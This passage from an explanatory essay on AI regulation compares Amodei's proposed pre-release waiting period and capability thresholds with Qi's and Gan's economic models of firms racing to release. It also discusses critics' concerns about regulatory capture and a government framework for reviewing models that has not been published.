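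This conclusion doesn't seem to follow from Qi's assumptions. Both firms face the same wait, so it reduces the value of every announcement date by the same proportion and leaves the best date unchanged. They should still announce at month 7.2 and release at month 9.2, with quality at 51 per cent. The rush Qi describes is more plausible if the wait applies to only one firm, because that firm would have to announce early to release at the same time as its rival. A firm might also hurry if the announcement itself attracted customers or investors.

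Qi's assumption that models get safer as they improve fits buggy software better than AI that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. AI companies also keep developing during a review, since they can start on the next model. Amodei's waiting period would restrict work on that next model. But if the period began when training ended, as in Anthropic's trial, a company might end a training run early to start the wait sooner. Evaluators would then need to check whether later training had turned the waiting model into a new one.

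Qi finds that a minimum standard works better than a fixed wait, because a firm gains nothing by announcing a model that hasn't met the standard. Amodei's capability thresholds resemble such a standard. They could delay development as well as release if the agency knew how much safety each level of capability required.

### Who writes the rules

Critics of Amodei's plan see a risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape an industry's rules to protect themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

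Part of Amodei's reply is the law's design. It would cover only companies at the frontier, so smaller ones would not bear its costs. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. These provisions are costly for Anthropic as well as for its rivals. They don't fully answer Le Pogam, because a small company that reached the frontier would have to pay for audits and evaluators from a much smaller budget.

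Secrecy strengthens the objection. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported in August that the government had not published its framework for reviewing models. Critics feared that the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for decisions to block a model, which would make favouritism easier to detect. A fixed wait leaves officials less room for favouritism than case-by-case approval does, although it takes less account of how dangerous each model is.

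In Gan's model, fewer competitors race more slowly, which makes the conflict harder to resolve. With two laboratories instead of three, the climb takes about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 per cent. With four, it takes under 15 months and the chance rises to 81 per cent. A regulator could therefore defend excluding new companies as a safety measure, even if it mainly protected the existing ones. A shared limit on research would slow the race without removing a competitor, but companies that agreed on one privately might break competition law. Amodei recognised this problem in his September plan, saying that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).
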